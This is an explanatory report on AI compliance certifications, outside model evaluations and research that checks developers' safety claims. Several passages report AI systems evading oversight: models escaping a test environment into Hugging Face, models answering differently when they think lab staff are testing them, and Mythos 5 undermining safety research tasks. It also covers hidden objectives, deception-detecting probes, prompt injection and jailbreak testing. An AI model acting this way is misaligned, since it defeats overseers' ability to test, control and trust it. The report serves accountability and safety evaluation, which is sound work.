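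A compliance report covers named products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) page lists eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and its platform for developers, and shows which are in scope for SOC 2 and two ISO standards on security and privacy. The list doesn't include the consumer version of ChatGPT or any individual model. OpenAI can therefore add a new model to ChatGPT Enterprise without changing the page.

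### What neither audit tests

Suppose a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, or lies to its users about work it hasn't done. An ISO 42001 auditor might check whether the developer has a procedure for finding such problems, and whether staff followed it and recorded the results. The auditor would not repeat the tests, and would have no common threshold for judging the results. An accountant doing a SOC 2 audit might never come across the problem, because a model can give dangerous answers while keeping customer data secure.

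A SOC 2 report on a product also doesn't show whether a developer can keep its models under control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, which is not one of the products on OpenAI's compliance page. ChatGPT Enterprise could therefore have a flawless SOC 2 report despite that incident.

Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 42001 certificate proves that a model complies with a particular law. In a SOC 2 audit, an accountant can find that a company's privacy controls worked as described even if the company trained its model unlawfully.

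These limits matter less to some buyers than to others. A law firm that wants to upload clients' documents to a chatbot has good reason to care more about SOC 2 than about the model's biological weapons risk. ISO 42001 certification is also some indirect evidence about safety, since a developer that has made someone responsible for test results is more likely to act on a bad one.

### Labels with no certificate behind them

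Some labels listed beside ISO 42001 and SOC 2 have no official certificate. No US agency certifies that a company complies with HIPAA, the health privacy law, so "HIPAA compliant" is the judgment of the supplier or a firm it hired. Yet Google Cloud includes HIPAA in a table headed "Certifications" for its Gemini products and marks it "Yes" for compliance. The table also has a row for FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator.

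Anthropic's wording is more accurate. It offers a "HIPAA-ready configuration" and a business associate agreement, the contract in which a supplier accepts legal duties for the health data it handles. A hospital should ask for this contract first because, unlike a label, the hospital can enforce it. OpenAI is also careful, writing only that ChatGPT for Healthcare "supports HIPAA-compliant use".

A claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is even weaker than a claim of HIPAA compliance, because HIPAA at least imposes duties that a regulator can enforce. The framework has "no direct certification path", as the security specialist Zeltser puts it, so a company that pays a consultant to compare its practices with the framework still gets no approval from NIST.

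FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services that federal agencies use, is different because a government makes the decision. An assessor tests the service against security controls chosen by the government, and the authorisation has a level, such as Low or Moderate, that reflects how much harm a breach could do. OpenAI has authorisations at both levels, but they apply to separate government versions of ChatGPT and its developer platform. On the platform, they cover only "supported methods and models" that customers reach through a dedicated government connection. A private company that buys the ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise isn't buying the authorised service. FedRAMP also concerns security, so an authorised chatbot may still give bad advice.

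### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what an AI system does. It is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing records. According to Schellman, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose founders include people from Anthropic, developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

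To get the certificate, a company has to let testers attack its agent. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, reports that certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, and that testing continues at least quarterly. KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, one of its AI platforms, had been through more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered invented answers, harmful content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

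A large number of tests shows how much work the testers did, but buyers also need to know how many the agent failed and how many failures would have disqualified it. They should also check what the certificate covers. KPMG calls itself the first of the Big Four accounting firms "to achieve AIUC-1 certification", but the certificate is for one platform. KPMG describes a product's certificate as if it covered the company, the reverse of what IBM did.

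Quarterly testing is an advantage over a yearly visit because a supplier can change an agent's behaviour overnight by switching to a new model. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, another audit firm in the scheme, so a buyer should ask for the version of the standard and the date of the last test. A good result applies only to the agent as a whole, including its filters and instructions.

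AIUC's scheme is less independent than ISO certification, in which separate organisations write the standard, issue certificates and accredit the certifiers. AIUC publishes its standard and, as Zeltser points out, also accredits the auditors. *AIUC-1*, an anonymous online guide, says that AIUC also issues the certificates, based on technical evaluation, while an auditor such as Schellman independently collects and reports evidence. The company that wants the certificate pays, as it does for ISO 42001 and SOC 2.

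AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, which could make its judgments either more or less reliable. Unlike an auditor on a fixed fee, an insurer that has to pay when an agent does damage has a strong reason to find the agent's weaknesses first. But this incentive applies only if certified companies buy the insurance and AIUC bears a good part of the losses itself. If most customers want the certificate for their marketing, AIUC earns more by approving agents than by rejecting them.

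In 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it "a promising step". She runs Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, which sells this kind of work, so her warnings carry more weight than her praise. She warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system, and that an evaluator who helped design the controls deserves scrutiny.

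### When certification fails

Outsiders can't tell how often companies fail these audits. Certifiers must keep client information confidential. Companies such as IBM and AWS publicise good results, but a company would have little reason to announce bad ones.

Some of the advertising suggests that a certificate can be easy to get. E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, says every client it has guided through ISO 42001 passed at the first attempt. It also says it typically completes the work within two weeks, from the initial assessment to support during both stages of the audit. IBM, with far more resources, said its process took under three months. The consultancy doesn't decide who gets a certificate, and its clients may have been well prepared. Still, two weeks is very little time to build a management system and show an auditor that it works.

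The most serious recent allegations concern Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies get SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower's post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), accused the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without proper checks. It also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were Indian firms operating through American shell companies. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary from a security research firm, adds that some conclusions allegedly existed before the period under review had ended, and that reports allegedly marked controls as effective when evidence was missing. Hundreds of companies may have relied on these reports.

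Delve denies this. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company wrote that it "does not issue compliance reports" and only helps customers organise information and meet requirements. It said independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

The allegations remain unproven. IANS and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* report them as claims, and the accounting commentator Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, says he has not verified them but finds them specific enough to take seriously. Inc. also reports that several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, announced they were moving to competitors. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by a company that sells privacy software, says Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. These departures don't prove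 fraud, because customers and investors may leave to protect their own reputations.

Delve's reply answers part of the accusation. Delve is right that the auditor who signs a report is responsible for it, and templates could explain why many reports looked alike, but not a conclusion written before the review period ended. If that happened, the auditors failed too, because customers pay for their independent judgment in a SOC 2 report. A buyer who saw only a SOC 2 badge on a trust page could not have noticed the problem, but one who asked for the full report could at least have looked up the accounting firm, checked its licence and compared the date of its opinion with the end of the review period.

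## What did the outside evaluators named in a system card check?

Third-party evaluators run the model themselves, often before its public release, which auditors working on ISO 42001 or SOC 2 rarely do. Developers cite these evaluators' work in system cards. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are private research groups, such as METR and Apollo Research.

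A claim about an outside test is stronger when the developer names the evaluator. If a developer misreported a METR result, METR could object in public, and the developer knows this when it writes the card. Readers can also look for METR's own account. If the developer doesn't name the evaluator, readers have only the developer's word that the test took place.

An evaluator normally reports what it found, and the developer decides whether to release the model, so a release doesn't mean that the evaluator approved it. Anthropic, for example, decided, perhaps rightly, to release Fable 5 even though the UK institute had made progress towards a jailbreak in brief testing.

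### What developers disclosed in 2026

To judge an outside test, a reader needs to know which version of the model the evaluator had, how long it had access, what that access included, and which risks it examined. The reader also needs to know whether the evaluator could publish its findings without the developer editing them. Developers varied widely in how much of this they disclosed in 2026.

xAI writes in its *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) that it gave third-party evaluators an early snapshot of the model to test its policy on which requests to refuse. xAI doesn't name the evaluators in that passage or say how long they had. The card's results come from the final version unless xAI says otherwise, so xAI and the evaluators may have tested different versions.

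The test was also limited to refusals. It can show whether Grok turns down a request for help with a weapon, but not how useful Grok's help would be to someone who got past the refusal. A buyer who knew only that third parties had tested Grok 4.20 might assume they had measured both.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), Google's safety report on what was then its most powerful model, has separate sections on independent external testing for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The part on whether Argon had reached Google's thresholds for loss of control has no such section. Google could truthfully say that outsiders had tested Argon, but that wouldn't show they had tested it for every risk in the report.

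This is still more than Google disclosed in April 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". According to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK institute had taken part, published a card a week later that did not mention outside testing, and on 28 April added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Mowshowitz wrote of Gemini 3 that he did not understand why Google had not named the testing institutions.

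Anthropic named METR in its September card for Mythos 5.1 and said METR's testing was consistent with one of the company's risk assessments. "Consistent with" is weaker than "confirmed", because a short test that finds nothing is consistent with both low risk and a danger the testers had no time to find.

An evaluator's own figures can also be less favorable to the developer than a one-line summary. When Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.2, in November, Mowshowitz disputed one of the company's findings using METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

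### What access evaluators get

OpenAI says it gave outside testers early versions of its models, and that those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the models both with and without safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer could get from the model, and testing without them shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated them.

Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it produces before it answers. Reading it can help a tester tell whether a model failed at a dangerous task or chose not to do it.

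OpenAI also shared "select evaluation results" with testers, so it decided which of its own findings they saw. OpenAI says the outside tests supplement its own tests under its Preparedness Framework. The outside tests include METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, and a test of practical virology knowledge from SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Both are useful checks on particular abilities, but neither checks whether OpenAI followed its framework.

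Testing a capable model can be dangerous. OpenAI has reported that Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, was running hacking exercises that were meant to be offline when a configuration error let the models reach the internet. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict testers' access, though they could also use the risk as an excuse.

Another problem is that developers may train later models on the test questions. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a way to deal with this. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations would test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential questions inside an encrypted environment, so Google could not use the questions to improve its scores. A good score would mean more under these conditions, but Google still chose the model, and it does not consider Flash Lite its most powerful.

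### The voluntary US arrangement

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, examine their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their earlier agreements, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that US officials were alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. CAISI said it would evaluate models before deployment and research their capabilities and security risks, but did not say it would approve them.

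In June the government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos and Fable, and it later set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. At the end of September, technology executives including Google's Sundar Pichai and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police the risks of their own systems.

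After what happened to Anthropic, other developers may not feel entirely free to refuse, but the White House has shown little interest in making the process compulsory. In the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an official told Curi (2026) that the people at these companies "are not 12-year-olds" and that the companies could slow down their models themselves if they thought the situation was so dire.

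Google announced Gemini 4 Argon a day after the White House meeting. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Google said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access to the model. Google released Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it would gather testers' feedback before releasing it widely.

Google's reported statement is about access. In it, Google didn't name the government's vetting process, say that officials had finished testing, or describe what they had found. A customer who told its board that the US government had cleared Argon would be claiming much more than Google did.

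### What the law requires

Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must normally use outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, summarises the rule and its two exceptions in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Signatories don't need an outside evaluator if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if they made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception could matter a good deal in a field with few qualified evaluators.

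The Code also requires evaluators to have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Signatories must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. In xAI's account of Grok 4.20's release, the only access described is an early snapshot for testing refusals, which would fall well short of adequate access on its own.

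A signatory that names no outside evaluator in its system card hasn't necessarily broken the Code, because one of the exceptions may apply or the details may be in the confidential report to the AI Office. Buyers can reasonably ask the company which explanation applies.

SB 53 requires less. A large frontier developer releasing a new frontier model must disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to use any. If it used none, it could comply by saying so, unless its own framework promises more. Such promises tend to be weak. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company "may solicit" outside input. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a developer that uses Google's term for danger thresholds says it "may use" more external evaluators if it needs their expertise.

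### How independent are the evaluators?

Companies pay the auditors who certify them, and evaluators can face the same conflict of interest. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, which avoids part of the conflict, but it still needs their permission to test an unreleased model. Where access is voluntary, a developer can choose a different evaluator next time, so an evaluator that wants to keep working may hesitate to publish a harsh report even if the developer doesn't pay it.

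Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the attack, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

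The timing rebuts the narrow charge that an investigator's husband sat on the board while she was investigating, but doesn't rule out that the two already had close professional ties. AI companies and safety officials reply more generally that the field has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models.

A critic of the industry gives that reply some support. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team (interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, *Scientific American*). Many people with those skills will have worked at a lab. A rule against hiring them would make evaluators look more independent but probably worse at finding problems.

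Evaluators also need to be free to report what they find. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

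The critics Krywko interviewed doubt that this would work. Legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that evaluators would come to think like their hosts. She also expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial. Chiodo worries that evaluators would befriend the staff and find it harder to criticise them. But he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Evaluators who talk to staff every day will probably understand a company better, but will find it harder to stay independent.

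Amodei's promise about unfavourable findings is valuable, but outsiders can't check it from a report with passages removed. They would need the evaluator to say publicly that it agreed with each removal, or at least to be free to say that it disagreed.

### What testing cannot show

Even an independent evaluator with plenty of time can establish only some kinds of claim. Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that regulators and developers expect too much from tests that observe what a model does.

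Their argument has three premises. Laws and other governance texts increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and has limited ability to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can usually see only a model's outputs. And a model that hides a bad property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. A clean test record therefore can't prove that the property is absent.

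The argument applies to some claims much more than others.

| Claim about a model | What testing its behaviour can show |
|---|---|
| It can do a certain dangerous task | One clear success is enough |
| It gives biased answers at a certain rate | The rate on the kinds of question tested |
| It cannot give expert help with a novel weapon | Nobody got such help with the time and methods available |
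| It has no hidden objectives | The testers saw no sign of any |

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims like the first two. Anthropic's judgment that its models have not crossed CB-2 resembles the third, which is one reason more capable testers or a longer trial could lead to a different judgment.

There is some evidence that models respond to who is testing them. In August, researchers at the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered more cautiously when they thought they were talking to an AI lab's employees. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so reading their chain of thought may not reveal the problem. The study gives the third premise some empirical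 support, though it doesn't show that any model was hiding a dangerous objective.

The second premise, about access, is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access that 21 governance texts seemed to assume with what evaluators routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They concluded that better access arrangements could close the gap for the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, but that no widely used tools could close it for SB 53. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the original law, and they acknowledge that their ratings involve judgment. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in the vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 has its own civil penalties.

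Access in the EU has improved since the period they studied. The Commission has been able to demand a model's weights since August 2026, and the Code's conditions on access cover more than a model's outputs. But better access helps only if evaluators know what to look for inside a model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a technique that reads a model's internal signals and caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the technique would still raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer. Seth and Sankarapu admit that such methods are immature and propose a voluntary trial before anyone makes them compulsory.

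The first premise overstates what the two laws require. SB 53 and the AI Act require developers to assess serious risks, but neither requires them to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a statute with documents or its own declaration. Their argument therefore shows that a developer can comply without anyone knowing whether its model has a hidden objective, not that developers are failing to comply. A buyer should not infer from a developer's compliance that its model has no hidden objectives.

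Defenders of current practice reply that regulators in any industry rarely have proof that a risk is absent. Aviation and medical regulators accept evidence that a risk is low enough, and AI developers could combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of advanced AI models. Unlike aircraft, these models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

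Developers can design safeguards on the assumption that the model may be hiding something. They can limit what it can reach, monitor what it does and require a person to approve risky actions. Evaluators then need to check claims about the safeguards rather than the model's inner workings. Seth and Sankarapu object that this limits the risk only while the safeguards work, and OpenAI's models did get out of a test environment in July. But outside evaluators can test a safeguard by attacking it, even when they can't tell what the model is hiding.

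## How well do the claims hold up when researchers check them?

Some researchers check developers' claims by reading what a company has published and judging whether it supports them, without testing any models. *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on the same tests. The study used a three-point scale that Mahule describes as OECD-aligned.

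| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Mahule's abstract doesn't define the three levels or identify who scored the claims. About four in ten claims fall in the middle level, and a stricter or more lenient scorer could move many of them. Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, but this accounts only for chance in which claims were sampled. The range is also about as narrow as if all 412 claims were independent, although they come from just 92 documents. Claims in the same document probably have similar levels of support, so the real uncertainty is larger. The figures also cover more than developers' own claims, because Stanford produces the HELM reports.

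An unsubstantiated claim can still be true. If a model card says that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, the developer has documented how the model handles those requests. If the developer also publishes the test method and results, it has supported the claim. Whether the claim is true depends on what the model does when people use it. Most of the studies below examine documentation or support, and very few examine whether claims are true.

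### Is the information there at all?

Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the model cards there vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 of them. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, which is how well people can understand why a model gives the answers it does. The paper treats interpretability as safety-critical, which is debatable because a developer that leaves it out may have nothing to report.

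*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 98,000 models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components. Only 9.8% of the models had an entry for a safety risk assessment, and 16.7% had one for technical limitations. None had an entry for intended use, which is a standard part of a model card. The method most likely missed this information, so it may have missed some safety assessments too. Many models on the platform are also small or experimental, and nobody would expect a formal risk assessment for them.

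The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their main models. The index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

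The average score had risen by 21 points in the 2024 edition, but Stanford announced the new results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history, and disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies that sell to other businesses disclosed considerably more. They averaged around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, perhaps because business customers ask more questions.

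The index team scored models such as Claude 4, o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced. Companies also earn points for disclosing information regardless of what it shows, so a company that published alarming test results could outscore one that had a safer model and disclosed nothing about it.

### Does the published evidence support the claim?

The largest developers publish far more than most people who upload models to Hugging Face, but outsiders still can't check much of it. In *From Claim to Check*, another paper at ICML 2026, Chaudhury examined whether anyone could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with them. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what the testers had used. Chaudhury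 calls the study a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims had been a random sample, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

Claims about biological and chemical weapons are especially hard to check. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three lacked adequate examples of the test material and adequate detail about the test conditions. Developers have a good reason not to publish questions about weapons, but that reason applies less to test conditions, such as which tools the model could use.

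Even a detailed report may not tell customers about the version they are using. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is about forty pages long and includes safety scores for several variants. But *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI identifies these variants only by family names such as "gpt-5-thinking", while developers who build on GPT-5 can choose between dated versions. An auditor therefore can't tell which dated version produced the scores.

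Simula, a Norwegian research centre, reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use.

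The researchers' most serious criticism was about presentation. Anthropic reported in the card that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that the new model and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection and handling self-harm risks. But these findings appeared beneath what the researchers considered a reassuring headline, and someone who read only the headline would not have known that the model had become worse in these respects. A sevenfold increase could still leave the behaviour rare, so readers need the underlying rates to judge how serious it is.

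Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training. It also criticised an Anthropic safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes such requests to an Opus model, so this criticism does not apply to the current version.

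Researchers can also check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) does this for part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. METR was sceptical of survey evidence, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it can't be used to judge Mythos.

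Developers often don't publish enough of their reasoning for anyone to review it. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives OpenAI's o3 as an example. o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI concluded that it fell just short of the "high" risk threshold and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, chose some of his examples because they were bad, so the examples don't show how common such gaps are.

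### How much do the safety frameworks promise?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

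Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores look very low partly because the team deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was expected to meet yet. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting provisions that already exist.

The frameworks shared several gaps. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do, not safeguards. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

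The team scored what companies had promised, not whether the promises were wise or kept. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. The paper discloses that the team's employer, the nonprofit SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

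The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. The table compares these grades with the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 |
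|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F | Not graded |

The two assessments rank the companies in nearly the same order, which is some evidence that neither depends entirely on its scorers' personal preferences. Meta and Google DeepMind swap places because Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for describing specific threat scenarios and marked Google down for discretionary wording.

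The overall grades are harder to interpret. The panel also considered matters such as military contracts, so a D doesn't mean that a company's compliance claims are false. An earlier edition had 33 indicators, so a change in grade over time could partly reflect a change in the test. The panel may well be right, but it isn't neutral, because the institute campaigns on AI risk and the panel includes the founder of Encode, whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex. The panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for the most extreme risks.

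### Have companies kept their earlier promises?

Promises to publish something are the easiest to check. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve that had published one and named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

xAI did publish one, but late. In February 2025 it released a draft and said it planned to update it within three months. The final version came out in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. None of this proves that xAI removed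 the thresholds because of Grok 4, but anyone who had relied on the draft would have been badly misled about what the company would do.

Other companies have changed their promises openly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. The four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

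Some of these changes may be sensible responses to new information. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell these from retreats unless the company publishes a list of changes and the reasons for them. These cases don't show how often companies keep their promises, since researchers and critics tend to record the failures.

### How weak tests make models look less capable

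A developer that wants to show its model can't do something dangerous has to try hard to make the model do it. Researchers call this elicitation, and it includes giving the model suitable tools, writing good instructions and allowing it several attempts. If the developer does this badly, the model can get a low score even if it is capable of the dangerous task.

Stein-Perlman used RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, to illustrate the problem. He first gave this example in a 2025 post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, and repeated it that June. It concerns four tasks that Anthropic modified and ran for its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*. A score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's solution.

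Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic scored the previous model, informally known as Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21, but METR had earlier scored it at 0.51 on the same tasks. If the scores are comparable, the gap between testers (0.30) was about ten times the gap between models (0.03).

The two scores may not be comparable. Stein-Perlman made the comparison, not METR, and Anthropic warned in the card that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but acknowledged in the first post that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he hadn't investigated it. Even 0.51 is well below an expert's score. Anthropic also had other evidence, including a 23% success rate on difficult programming problems, against a threshold of 50%. The gap is a good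 reason to doubt the 0.21, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the danger.

Two other cases in Stein-Perlman's June post are clearer. Meta ran cybersecurity tests on its models and concluded from the low scores that the models were far from dangerous. When other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman says the model still didn't have dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion was true, but its evidence didn't support it. Google DeepMind originally reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for multiple attempts and got about 0.72.

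The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Counting success in any of several attempts is fairer when users can easily tell which attempt worked, as they often can with computer code. It is less fair for a laboratory procedure, where a failed attempt could take weeks.

All of these errors can happen without intent to mislead. A tester may be short of time before a release, or the model may stop too early or put its answer in the wrong format. Some restrictions are for safety, as when Google blocked internet access during its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most such problems make a model look less capable than it is, and a developer hoping to release the model has little commercial reason to look for them.

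Independent testers face the same difficulty. METR wrote in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) that it had performed only basic elicitation and that nobody can prove a technique couldn't be improved. A careful developer would therefore say that its testers could not get the model to do something with the methods they tried, and would describe those methods.

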